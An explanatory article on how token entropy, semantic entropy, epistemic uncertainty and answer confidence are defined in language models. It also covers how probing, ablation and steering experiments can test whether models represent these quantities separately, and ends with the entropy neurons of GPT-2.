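# Token entropy, epistemic uncertainty and answer confidence in the activations of language models

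## What are token entropy, epistemic uncertainty and answer confidence?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Such a model can be uncertain in more than one sense. Several next words may be equally suitable. The model may lack a fact it needs to answer a question, or it may give a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. If a user asks how sure it is, it will also give a number. Researchers have measures for all of these, and because the measures often rise and fall together, they can be mistaken for measures of a single quantity. Testing whether the model's activations hold one such signal or several requires first defining each quantity and specifying how to compute it.

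### From text to a next-token distribution

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first looks up a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) for each token of its input. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-2-7B and 80 in Llama-2-70B. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector. This running sum is usually called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, write it hₚˡ(x), for layer l, position p and input x.

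After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the latest position by a large matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(t | x) = exp(zₜ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Here x is all the text so far, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to x and runs the model again. Before drawing a token, the program may divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and one above 1 flattens the distribution.

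### Token entropy and the likelihood of a sequence

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at one position:

H(x) = −Σₜ p(t | x) ln p(t | x)

Token entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it has a maximum of ln V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. It is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm and in bits when calculated with base 2; one bit is about 0.69 nats. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) uses token entropy to identify tokens that a small model seems uncertain about, and does not consider uncertainty about the meaning of a whole answer.

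In practice, the sum often leaves out part of the vocabulary. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) used commercial interfaces that return only the twenty most likely tokens. They assigned the remaining probability to a single "other" token, and note that this probably makes their entropies slightly too low.

High token entropy can reflect uncertainty about a fact or only about wording. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has written "1,", the start of a price, and gives substantial probability to both "699" and "499". A little later, after "1,699 with", the candidates are "an" and "the". If the model splits its probability evenly between the two candidates each time, the token entropy is 0.69 nats in both places, although only the first choice changes the stated price.

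A whole answer s has a likelihood too. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so the logarithm is a sum:

ln p(s | x) = Σᵢ ln p(sᵢ | s₍₁…ᵢ₋₁₎, x)

This sum grows with length, even when the model is no less sure of each token. If every token has probability 0.9, a one-token answer has likelihood 0.9 and a six-token answer 0.53. Many researchers therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and concede that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

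### Semantic entropy

One can also compute entropy over whole answers rather than single tokens, but this counts two phrasings of the same answer as different outcomes, and the difference in wording usually doesn't matter. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy to address this, and Farquhar's later paper with Kossen refined the method and tested it more widely.

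The procedure starts by sampling several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at temperature 1, with the most improbable tokens cut off. The next step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, and a second model makes that judgement with the question in view. The question matters here: "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence. A new answer joins a group if it matches one existing member, and opens a group of its own if it matches none. Kuhn and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier, DeBERTa-large, for the entailment test. When they labelled 300 answers by hand as a check, the classifier was right for 92.7% on the question set TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The last step adds up the probability in each group c and takes the entropy over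 groups:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the groups c

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so both sums have to be estimated. The main estimator of Farquhar and colleagues adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the sampled answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. A simpler "discrete" version ignores the probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group, n_c/N. It needs only the text of the answers and performed about as well. With ten samples, however, its entropy estimate cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, no matter how many answers the model might have given. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) replaced this discrete version, also called a histogram estimator, with a Bayesian one that needed only 59% as many samples for the same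 quality of error detection.

An example with numbers shows what the grouping does. Kossen and colleagues mention three ways of giving the French capital, and one can suppose that ten samples contain them in these proportions:

| Answer | Samples | Share | −share × ln share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| It's Paris | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

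The entropy over strings is the sum of the last column, about 1.03 nats. If the model only ever produces these three strings, in these proportions, all of this entropy comes from the first token, which is "Paris", "It" or "The", and the token entropy at every later position is zero. All ten answers entail one another in context, so they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0.

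Most real cases fall in between. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats, but the semantic entropy is only 0.33 because it merges the two answers that mean Paris. If "Rome" replaces "It's Paris", all three answers have different meanings and both entropies are 0.94.

Grouping answers by meaning improves error prediction. Farquhar and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a random right one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings.

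Semantic entropy still depends on choices that have little to do with the model's knowledge. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The entailment test put these answers in different groups, so the method treated consistent answers as uncertain. In the two founding papers, Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature and sampling method can change performance significantly, whereas Farquhar and colleagues did not find their version particularly sensitive to sampling settings. It is best not to directly compare semantic entropies from studies with different settings.

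### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

We can compute token entropy and semantic entropy from a model's output, while the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" classify uncertainty by its cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data or a better model could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much is known. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard example of a fair coin, for which no further training data would allow a better forecast than 50% heads. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with the question "What is 2+3?", where a model that has learnt addition has no reason to be unsure.

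Some examples are less clear-cut. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) treats the uncertainty in a question about tomorrow's temperature as purely aleatoric. But a weather forecast in the prompt would narrow the answer considerably, so which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what information we hold fixed.

The division has an exact form for next-token prediction. Write pₓ for the true distribution of the next token after context x, and qₓ for the model's distribution. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from the model's average loss, the negative log-probability it gives to the token that actually comes next:

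average loss = average of H(pₓ) + average of KL(pₓ ‖ qₓ)

The first term is the entropy of language itself, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero only when the model's distribution equals the true one. Now suppose that the model is calibrated, so that tokens to which it gives 70% do come next 70% of the time. Its average token entropy then equals its average loss, and the same split applies:

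average of H(qₓ) = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q_X)

H(Y | X) is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part, I(Y; X | q_X), is the information about the next token Y that is in the context X but not in the model's prediction q_X. This part can be large even when the model is calibrated. For example, a predictor that always outputs the overall frequency of each word is perfectly calibrated but uses none of the information in the context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families and reduced the loss by less than 0.34%, so it is reasonable to assume that these models are calibrated.

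This equation holds for averages over many contexts. At a single position we can observe only H(qₓ), which can be smaller than the true entropy. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten times each to flip a coin, with the word "fair" in half of the prompts. Both models answered "Heads" every time, with an entropy of at most 0.02 bits, whereas a fair coin flip has 1 bit. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total here would give a negative epistemic uncertainty.

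A common way round the problem is to use several models instead of one. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) takes the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction as the total uncertainty. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the model's parameters θ and the output, which one can compute as a difference:

I(θ; y | x) = H(average prediction) − average of the members' entropies

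If five models each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does each model's own prediction. The difference is 0, which correctly indicates no epistemic uncertainty. If the five models are each certain of a different birth date for the same person, the averaged prediction has an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so all 1.61 nats are correctly counted as epistemic.

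But five models that each spread their probability evenly over the 365 days of the year also produce a difference of 0, because their predictions are identical. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that mutual information measures divergence rather than ignorance, and that a uniform distribution can reflect either a lack of knowledge or knowledge that all outcomes are equally likely. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the related point that disagreement misses errors all members share, which are either counted in the members' average entropy or not recorded at all. So no formula can calculate a model's epistemic uncertainty from its outputs on one question, and every measure in use is a proxy.

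### Accuracy, answer confidence and stated confidence

Empirical accuracy is the simplest of the quantities. One samples N answers to a question, checks each against the correct answer and takes the share that are right:

accuracy(x) = (number of correct samples) / N

In the Paris example it is 10/10. It is a fact about the model's behaviour, and an outside observer needs an answer key to establish it.

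Answer confidence is the probability that the model assigns, by some internal or output measure, to its answer being correct. Several such measures exist, and they give different values. For multiple-choice questions, a common measure is the probability of the chosen option's token, which *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) uses as its baseline. For free answers, measures include the length-normalised likelihood and the share of sampled answers with the same meaning as the given answer. Another measure is P(True), for which the model generates several answers, then receives the list and one proposed answer to classify as true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token for "true".

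Two distributions can give the best answer the same confidence but differ in entropy, because entropy depends on the probabilities of all the answers. Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.5 and one other answer the remaining 0.5. The entropy over answers is 0.69 nats. If fifty other answers share the remaining half at 0.01 each, the confidence in the best answer is still 0.5, but the entropy is 2.65 nats. Dakhmouche and colleagues compared an entropy measure, semantic entropy, with a confidence measure, P(True), as predictors of error on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy did better for Llama-3.1-8B (an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.771) and slightly worse for SmolLM3-3B (0.813 against 0.827).

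Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, for example "90%". The model generates this number as text, so the next-token distributions that produce it have their own token entropy. A model can give nearly all the probability to the tokens of "90%" even when only one in ten of its sampled answers is right. The definitions don't require stated confidence to match empirical accuracy or any internal measure of answer confidence, so any agreement between them comes from training.

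### Four cases in which the quantities part

The Paris question distinguishes wording from meaning, and the other cases in the table distinguish the remaining quantities. The table's entries apply only if the model's output distribution fits the case as described, which the coin experiment shows is not guaranteed.

| Case | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Epistemic uncertainty | Answer confidence | Empirical accuracy |
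|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended story | High at many positions | High | Low | No correct answer to be confident of | Undefined |
| Fair coin flip | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | Low | 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Unknown birth date | High | High | High | Low | Near 0 |
| Misconception in all ten samples | Low | 0 | High, in the sense of removable error | High | 0 |

Ten stories about a lighthouse will have ten different plots, so both entropies are high even though the model isn't missing any fact. Similarly, the coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats at the token "heads" or "tails", and none of it comes from uncertainty about whether the coin is fair. If a model is asked for the birth date of someone absent from its training data and spreads its guesses evenly over the year, the entropy is ln 365, or 5.90 nats, with about 2.5 at the month and 3.4 at the day. From the outputs alone, this is hard to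 distinguish from a request to pick any day of the year. Giving the model an encyclopedia line with the birth date would reduce the entropy to zero in the first case but wouldn't change it in the second.

The misconception row of the table is hard to classify. Suppose all ten samples state, in the same words, that people use only a tenth of their brains. Every measure of spread is then at or near zero, but the divergence from the truth is very large. Some would not call this uncertainty, since the model shows none. In the terms of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the loss is reducible but shows up as miscalibration, because a calibrated model that assigns an answer a probability of nearly 100% is right nearly every time. The table's "high" means that more knowledge would remove the error, whether or not it is called uncertainty.

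### Why semantic entropy is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty

A model that lacks a fact tends to give a different answer each time it is asked, so semantic entropy is a popular but rough proxy for missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as "aleatoric semantic uncertainty", and *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that it misses epistemic uncertainty altogether. Much of this dispute comes from how the ensemble formula classifies entropy. The formula measures epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models, so with a single model it counts all the entropy as aleatoric, including any part that comes from ignorance. The measured spread over birth dates is still a sign of ignorance even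 when it is classed as aleatoric.

The more serious problem is that semantic entropy also rises when a question has several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. If N answers are equally good and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each has probability 1/N, and an uncertainty score based on likelihood is ln N. With twenty animals, the score is 3.0 nats even though the model knows all twenty.

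They tested the effect on 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. They scored each measure by its prediction–rejection ratio, which is 1 if the measure orders answers perfectly from worst to best and 0 if it does no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions and 0.429 on questions with several acceptable answers. Average token entropy fell by a similar amount, from 0.593 to 0.405, and stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

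Vague questions cause the opposite error. When a question needed clarification, the models in this study almost always picked one reading and answered it consistently, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Goloburda and colleagues therefore treat ambiguity in the question as separate from both missing knowledge and the existence of several good answers. Asking the user would resolve the ambiguity, but more training data would not supply the missing detail, so it doesn't fit well into either half of the usual division.

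Semantic entropy is low when a model is consistently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, with five samples per question. The average was close to zero for both correct answers (0.060) and incorrect ones (0.115), and semantic entropy distinguished the two little better than chance (AUROC 0.58). Comparing different models can catch some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several datasets and found that, when a model's own uncertainty was low, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. This comparison would still miss a misconception that all the models had learned from the same sources.

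## What would show that a model represents two of them separately?

If one linear probe accurately predicts semantic entropy from a model's hidden states and another accurately predicts whether the answer is correct, the model may represent two separate quantities, or it may represent a single signal, such as an estimate of how hard the question is, that correlates with both. The weakest evidence for two quantities is that a probe can decode each one. Stronger evidence is that the hidden states still predict one quantity when the other is held fixed. Stronger still is that removing one quantity's direction leaves the other intact, and the strongest is that steering along each direction changes only the behaviour associated with that quantity.

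### Decoding each quantity

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes w·h + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fitted to labelled examples. If the probe predicts a quantity well on new examples, the hidden states contain information about that quantity in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may not use this information, however. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the model are trained separately. In an experiment described there, Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the hidden states.

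A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can only learn this task by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper calls accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task selectivity. On ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags are therefore weak evidence about ELMo, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear.

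Random labels for words don't carry over directly to a quantity such as empirical accuracy, which belongs to a whole question. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of sentences. One option is to shuffle the targets among the examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, did this ten times and scored the probe by the share of the shuffled error that it removed:

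error reduction = 1 − (error on real targets) / (error on shuffled targets)

If a probe misses the true accuracy by 0.10 on average and by 0.25 after shuffling, the score is 0.6.

Selectivity can be misleading. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe, not from the hidden states.

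The bigger limitation for separating kinds of uncertainty is that shuffling the labels tests for memorisation but not for confounds. It breaks the link between the hidden states and everything that correlates with the target, so a probe for correctness that actually depends on the question's topic passes just as easily. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, for example, Ding and Zhang (2026) probed eight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on yes/no questions about cause and effect whose stated evidence contradicts common sense. The probes recovered the answer the evidence supports at least 96.9% of the time and beat shuffled labels by 0.30 to 0.36, but Ding and Zhang concede that their label was partly confounded with the format of the question.

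### Why token entropy is easy to decode near the last layer

The model computes its next-token distribution from the last hidden state, so anyone with that vector and the model's weights can calculate token entropy exactly. A linear probe can only approximate the calculation, since entropy is not a weighted sum of activations, but we should expect a good score near the last layer whether or not the model represents its uncertainty separately. The same holds for answer confidence when it is defined as the probability of the chosen option.

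Empirical accuracy depends on an answer key that the model doesn't have, and the semantic entropy of a long answer depends on tokens the model has yet to generate. Both correlate with token entropy, though, so part of a probe's score on either may come from that correlation.

One useful check, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state. In Ding and Zhang's test, it gave the right answer for only 50.0% to 58.3% of the questions, far below the probe's accuracy. The information was present at that depth, but in a form that the output layer could not yet turn into an answer. The model may also not use this information at all, and some representations of entropy are decodable but inactive.

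### Holding the other quantity fixed

Incremental R² measures how much the hidden states improve a prediction of one quantity, B, over a prediction from another quantity, A, alone. R² is the share of the variance in B that a prediction explains. The researcher predicts B from A, then from A and the hidden states together, and calculates the increase in R² on new examples. The test has to be repeated with A and B swapped. The last layers are a poor place to test predictions of token entropy, because the hidden states there are bound to improve them.

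Dakhmouche and colleagues made the same kind of comparison using AUROC instead of R². On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the probability of the chosen option predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.809 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.650 for Qwen3-8B. Adding information from the hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.812 for Llama and 0.829 for Qwen. A correctness probe for Llama could therefore be little more than a copy of the output probability. A probe for Qwen contains additional information, but this could still be how the remaining probability is spread over the other options, which the comparison did not control for.

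Measurement noise can produce an increment even when the model holds only one signal. Suppose that signal, s, has variance 1, and that A and B each equal s plus independent noise, also with variance 1. A then predicts B with an R² of 0.25. The hidden states contain s and predict B with an R² of 0.5, so they add 0.25 even though A and B measure the same thing. Semantic entropy from ten samples and accuracy over a handful of attempts are both noisy measures. More samples per question would reduce the false increment, and researchers can estimate its size by measuring A twice and checking how well the two measurements agree.

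### Removing a direction

A third test deletes one quantity's direction from the hidden states. For a direction v of length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

which has no component along v. The researcher then trains new probes on h′. If the quantity that belongs to v can no longer be decoded and the other quantity can, the two don't depend on the same direction. New probes are necessary because the old ones may fail only because their weights overlapped with v.

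One can also measure how the removal changes the model's output, which comes closer to testing whether the model uses the information. The evidence Belinkov reviews is mixed. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained probes for properties such as parts of speech and removed the directions the probes found. Removing the properties that were easiest to decode did not always do the most damage to the model's word predictions. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust hidden states, and the model's subject-verb agreement improved.

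Removing any direction changes the hidden state a little, so the effect of removing a specific direction has to be compared with a baseline. Ding and Zhang took 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in which of two things was the cause, and measured how far apart Qwen2.5-7B's next-token distributions were within each pair. Removing their direction at layer 27 reduced this difference by 96.3%, whereas removing a random direction left it almost unchanged. They also built a "sham" direction by running the same procedure on questions about made-up words. Removing it reduced the difference by 31.7%.

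The sham is a more demanding control than a random direction. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction contains on average a few hundredths of a percent of the variance, so removing it would do almost nothing in any experiment. A fair baseline direction should contain about as much variance as the direction under test. Ding and Zhang also tried LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear probe can extract about the label, and the difference fell by only 21.6%. This suggests that their direction also contained differences between the prompts other than the answer.

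### Steering each quantity

The strongest of the four tests is a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries. If one patient loses speech but still understands language, and another still speaks but understands little, damage to a single faculty is unlikely to explain both. In a language model, steering along the direction for stated confidence should change the number the model gives but not its token entropy, and steering along the direction for token entropy should change the entropy but not the number.

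Half of this result would be much weaker evidence. If one signal controls both behaviours, a small push may change the stated number while token entropy appears to stay the same because it is harder to move. The opposite result in the second experiment would rule this explanation out. Both experiments also need random directions of the same length as controls, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt the text.

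Each half of a double dissociation includes a claim that something did not change, and such claims need large samples. When Ding and Zhang shifted the component along their direction by two standard deviations, the accuracy of the spoken answers changed by at most 0.025. They call this a "finite-power null", meaning that the test could have missed a real effect. Copying the whole layer-27 hidden state from a matched prompt into the run corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers, so the layer influences the answer even though shifting it along one direction had no visible effect.

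If adding a vector increases a model's stated confidence, the vector may have changed an internal estimate of confidence, or it may only have raised the probability of a token such as "9". Asking for confidence in several formats, such as percentages and words, and checking that the same vector shifts them all helps to distinguish the two.

### Why a low cosine proves little

Many papers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A cosine near 0 is weak evidence of separate representations, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly always have one. The cosine between a fixed vector along the first axis and a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1 and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on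 average, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so the typical size is about 0.017, and roughly 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.033 and 0.033. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a cosine below 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy, which is not far from what unrelated vectors would give.

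Two probes can make nearly the same predictions even when the cosine similarity between their weight vectors is low. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the 8,192-dimensional hidden states in its data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Weights along the other dimensions barely affect the predictions but count fully in the cosine. If two probes share a component that makes up a tenth of each one's squared length, and the rest is unrelated noise along those other dimensions, their cosine is about 0.1.

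Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, propose a version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the hidden states:

weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The weighted cosine between probes u and v is the correlation between their outputs on the data. Probes were trained on 24 datasets for Llama-3.3-70B, with smaller sets of tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The weighted cosine between two probes predicted the AUROC of one probe on the other's data with an R² above 0.93 in every condition. For the ordinary cosine, R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

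The answer also depends on what kind of direction a study compares. Besides probe weights, studies commonly use the difference in means, which is the average hidden state when a quantity is high minus the average when it is low. Suppose a model represents quantities A and B separately, as the only two coordinates of its hidden state. Each coordinate has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

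The ideal probe for A uses only the first coordinate, so its weights are (1, 0), and those for B are (0, 1). Their cosine is 0. But when A is 1 unit higher, B is on average 0.8 units higher, and the difference in means for A is therefore proportional to (1, 0.8). For B it is proportional to (0.8, 1). The cosine between these vectors is 1.6/1.64, or about 0.98. Removing A's direction gives opposite impressions as well:

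| Kind of direction | For A | For B | Cosine | R² for A after removing A's direction | R² for B after removing A's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Difference in means | (1, 0.8) | (0.8, 1) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.36 |

Removing the probe's direction leaves B intact, but a new probe can still predict much of A from B. Removing the difference in means makes A impossible to predict linearly, but also removes most of B. The remaining 0.36 of B is exactly the share of its variance that A could not predict. Readers who saw only the first row would conclude that the quantities are separate, and those who saw only the second might conclude that they are nearly the same.

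Multiplying probe weights by the covariance matrix Σ converts them into a difference-in-means direction, which in the example turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.8). Brain researchers use this conversion, due to Haufe and colleagues, because a decoder's weights partly reflect correlations among its inputs, as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a difference in means as a displacement between hidden states and probe weights as a rule for measuring those states, and the two transform differently when the coordinates change. The angle between two directions also depends on the choice of inner product, the formula that defines angles in the space. If we rescale the example so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two kinds of direction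 coincide, and the cosine between the directions for A and B is 0.8, the same as the correlation between A and B.

### Confounds

Even a well-controlled comparison can go wrong if another property of the questions, such as their format, varies along with the quantities. A model's token entropy tends to be lower when it chooses between four letters than when it begins a free answer, and its accuracy may differ too, so a dataset that mixes both formats allows a probe to predict either quantity by detecting the format. Wording can matter even within a format. Ding and Zhang fitted probes on five phrasings of their questions, and when they tested each probe on the other phrasings, accuracy averaged only 0.672.

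**Topic** can mislead a probe in a similar way. If a model does well on geography and badly on chess, a probe that recognises chess questions will predict errors. Testing the probe on topics excluded from its training data exposes this. **Difficulty** is harder to control for because it affects nearly every measure. Harder questions tend to raise semantic entropy and lower both accuracy and stated confidence. One remedy is to compare questions with the same empirical accuracy. Another is to compare right and wrong sampled answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty and topic constant.

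**Token position** can confound a probe when hidden states come from different places in a text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought would succeed. Success was more common for states from early in the chain, so the study shuffled labels only among states at the same position. A probe that relied on position alone would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. AUROC was higher with the real labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B. Shuffling labels within topics or formats would test for those confounds in the same way.

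The directions of two probes are hard to compare if the probes were trained on different prompts. Miao and Ungar trained their accuracy probe on hidden states from a prompt that asked only for an answer, and their stated-confidence probe on hidden states from a prompt that asked only for a rating. The probes' weights could differ because the tasks differ, even if the model used the same signal in both. Fitting both probes to the same hidden states avoids this problem.

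## Where is token entropy represented, and does the model use it?

A language model's next-token distribution always has an entropy, whether or not the model tracks it. Probes can't show whether it does, especially near the last layer, where the hidden state determines the entropy exactly. Experiments that change individual neurons or directions and then measure the output are more informative. Researchers have found neurons in the final layer that raise or lower entropy while barely affecting which token is most likely. Earlier layers contain directions that correlate with entropy, but changing the activations along them has had little effect on the output.

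### Entropy neurons

The feed-forward step in each layer has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number n, its activation, from the hidden state and adds n·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector of output weights. In the last layer, w normally raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. A few neurons in GPT-2 have large output weights but almost no such effect. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because increasing their activations changed the entropy of the output more than increasing other neurons' activations did. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how they work.

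The explanation involves a normalisation step just before the output. The model takes the final hidden state x, subtracts the mean of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Only then does it multiply by the unembedding matrix W, which produces the logits. Apart from some learned constants,

z = W(x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

An entropy neuron's output weights point in a direction that W maps almost to zero. When the neuron fires, it makes x longer but hardly changes the numerator. The standard deviation in the denominator grows, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. The softmax distribution becomes flatter, but the tokens keep their ranking. This has the same effect as raising the temperature by an amount that can differ at each position.

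Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.44 nats. If an entropy neuron adds a component at right angles to the hidden state and √3 times as long, the hidden state's length doubles and the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy rises to 0.83 nats.

In GPT-2 Small, W maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens but nearly ignores about a dozen directions. This is surprising because one might expect training to use all 768. Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular values of W, which measure how strongly it stretches each of 768 perpendicular directions, and found a sharp drop to nearly zero around the 755th. The six entropy neurons they studied write almost exclusively into the directions after the drop. Training penalises large weights, so it would probably shrink a neuron's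 large weights unless they improved the predictions.

The mechanism was tested by replacing each neuron's activation with its average over web text and measuring the change in the model's loss, once normally and once with the standard deviation used in the normalisation held at its original value. Holding it fixed removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons but made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The share of the entropy neurons' effect that passed through the normalisation was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 but 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, so the mechanism is common but its importance varies between models.

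One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, reduces the loss from confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one web text, the model gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", but the writer had misspelt the word as "Mesotheraphy". The neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

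### What makes an entropy neuron fire

Repeated text gives the clearest evidence of what activates these neurons. When a passage occurs twice, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The model's predictions become very confident, sometimes too confident. For example, if "Mr. Smith" appeared earlier, the model may predict "Smith" too confidently after the next "Mr.", which may introduce someone else.

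Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model's entropy and loss both dropped sharply in the second half. When they capped neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first half, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, which shows that the neuron had been keeping entropy up. The same intervention reduced entropy by up to 20% in 1,000 natural texts that contained a repeated string of six tokens, so the artificial passages exaggerate the neuron's usual effect.

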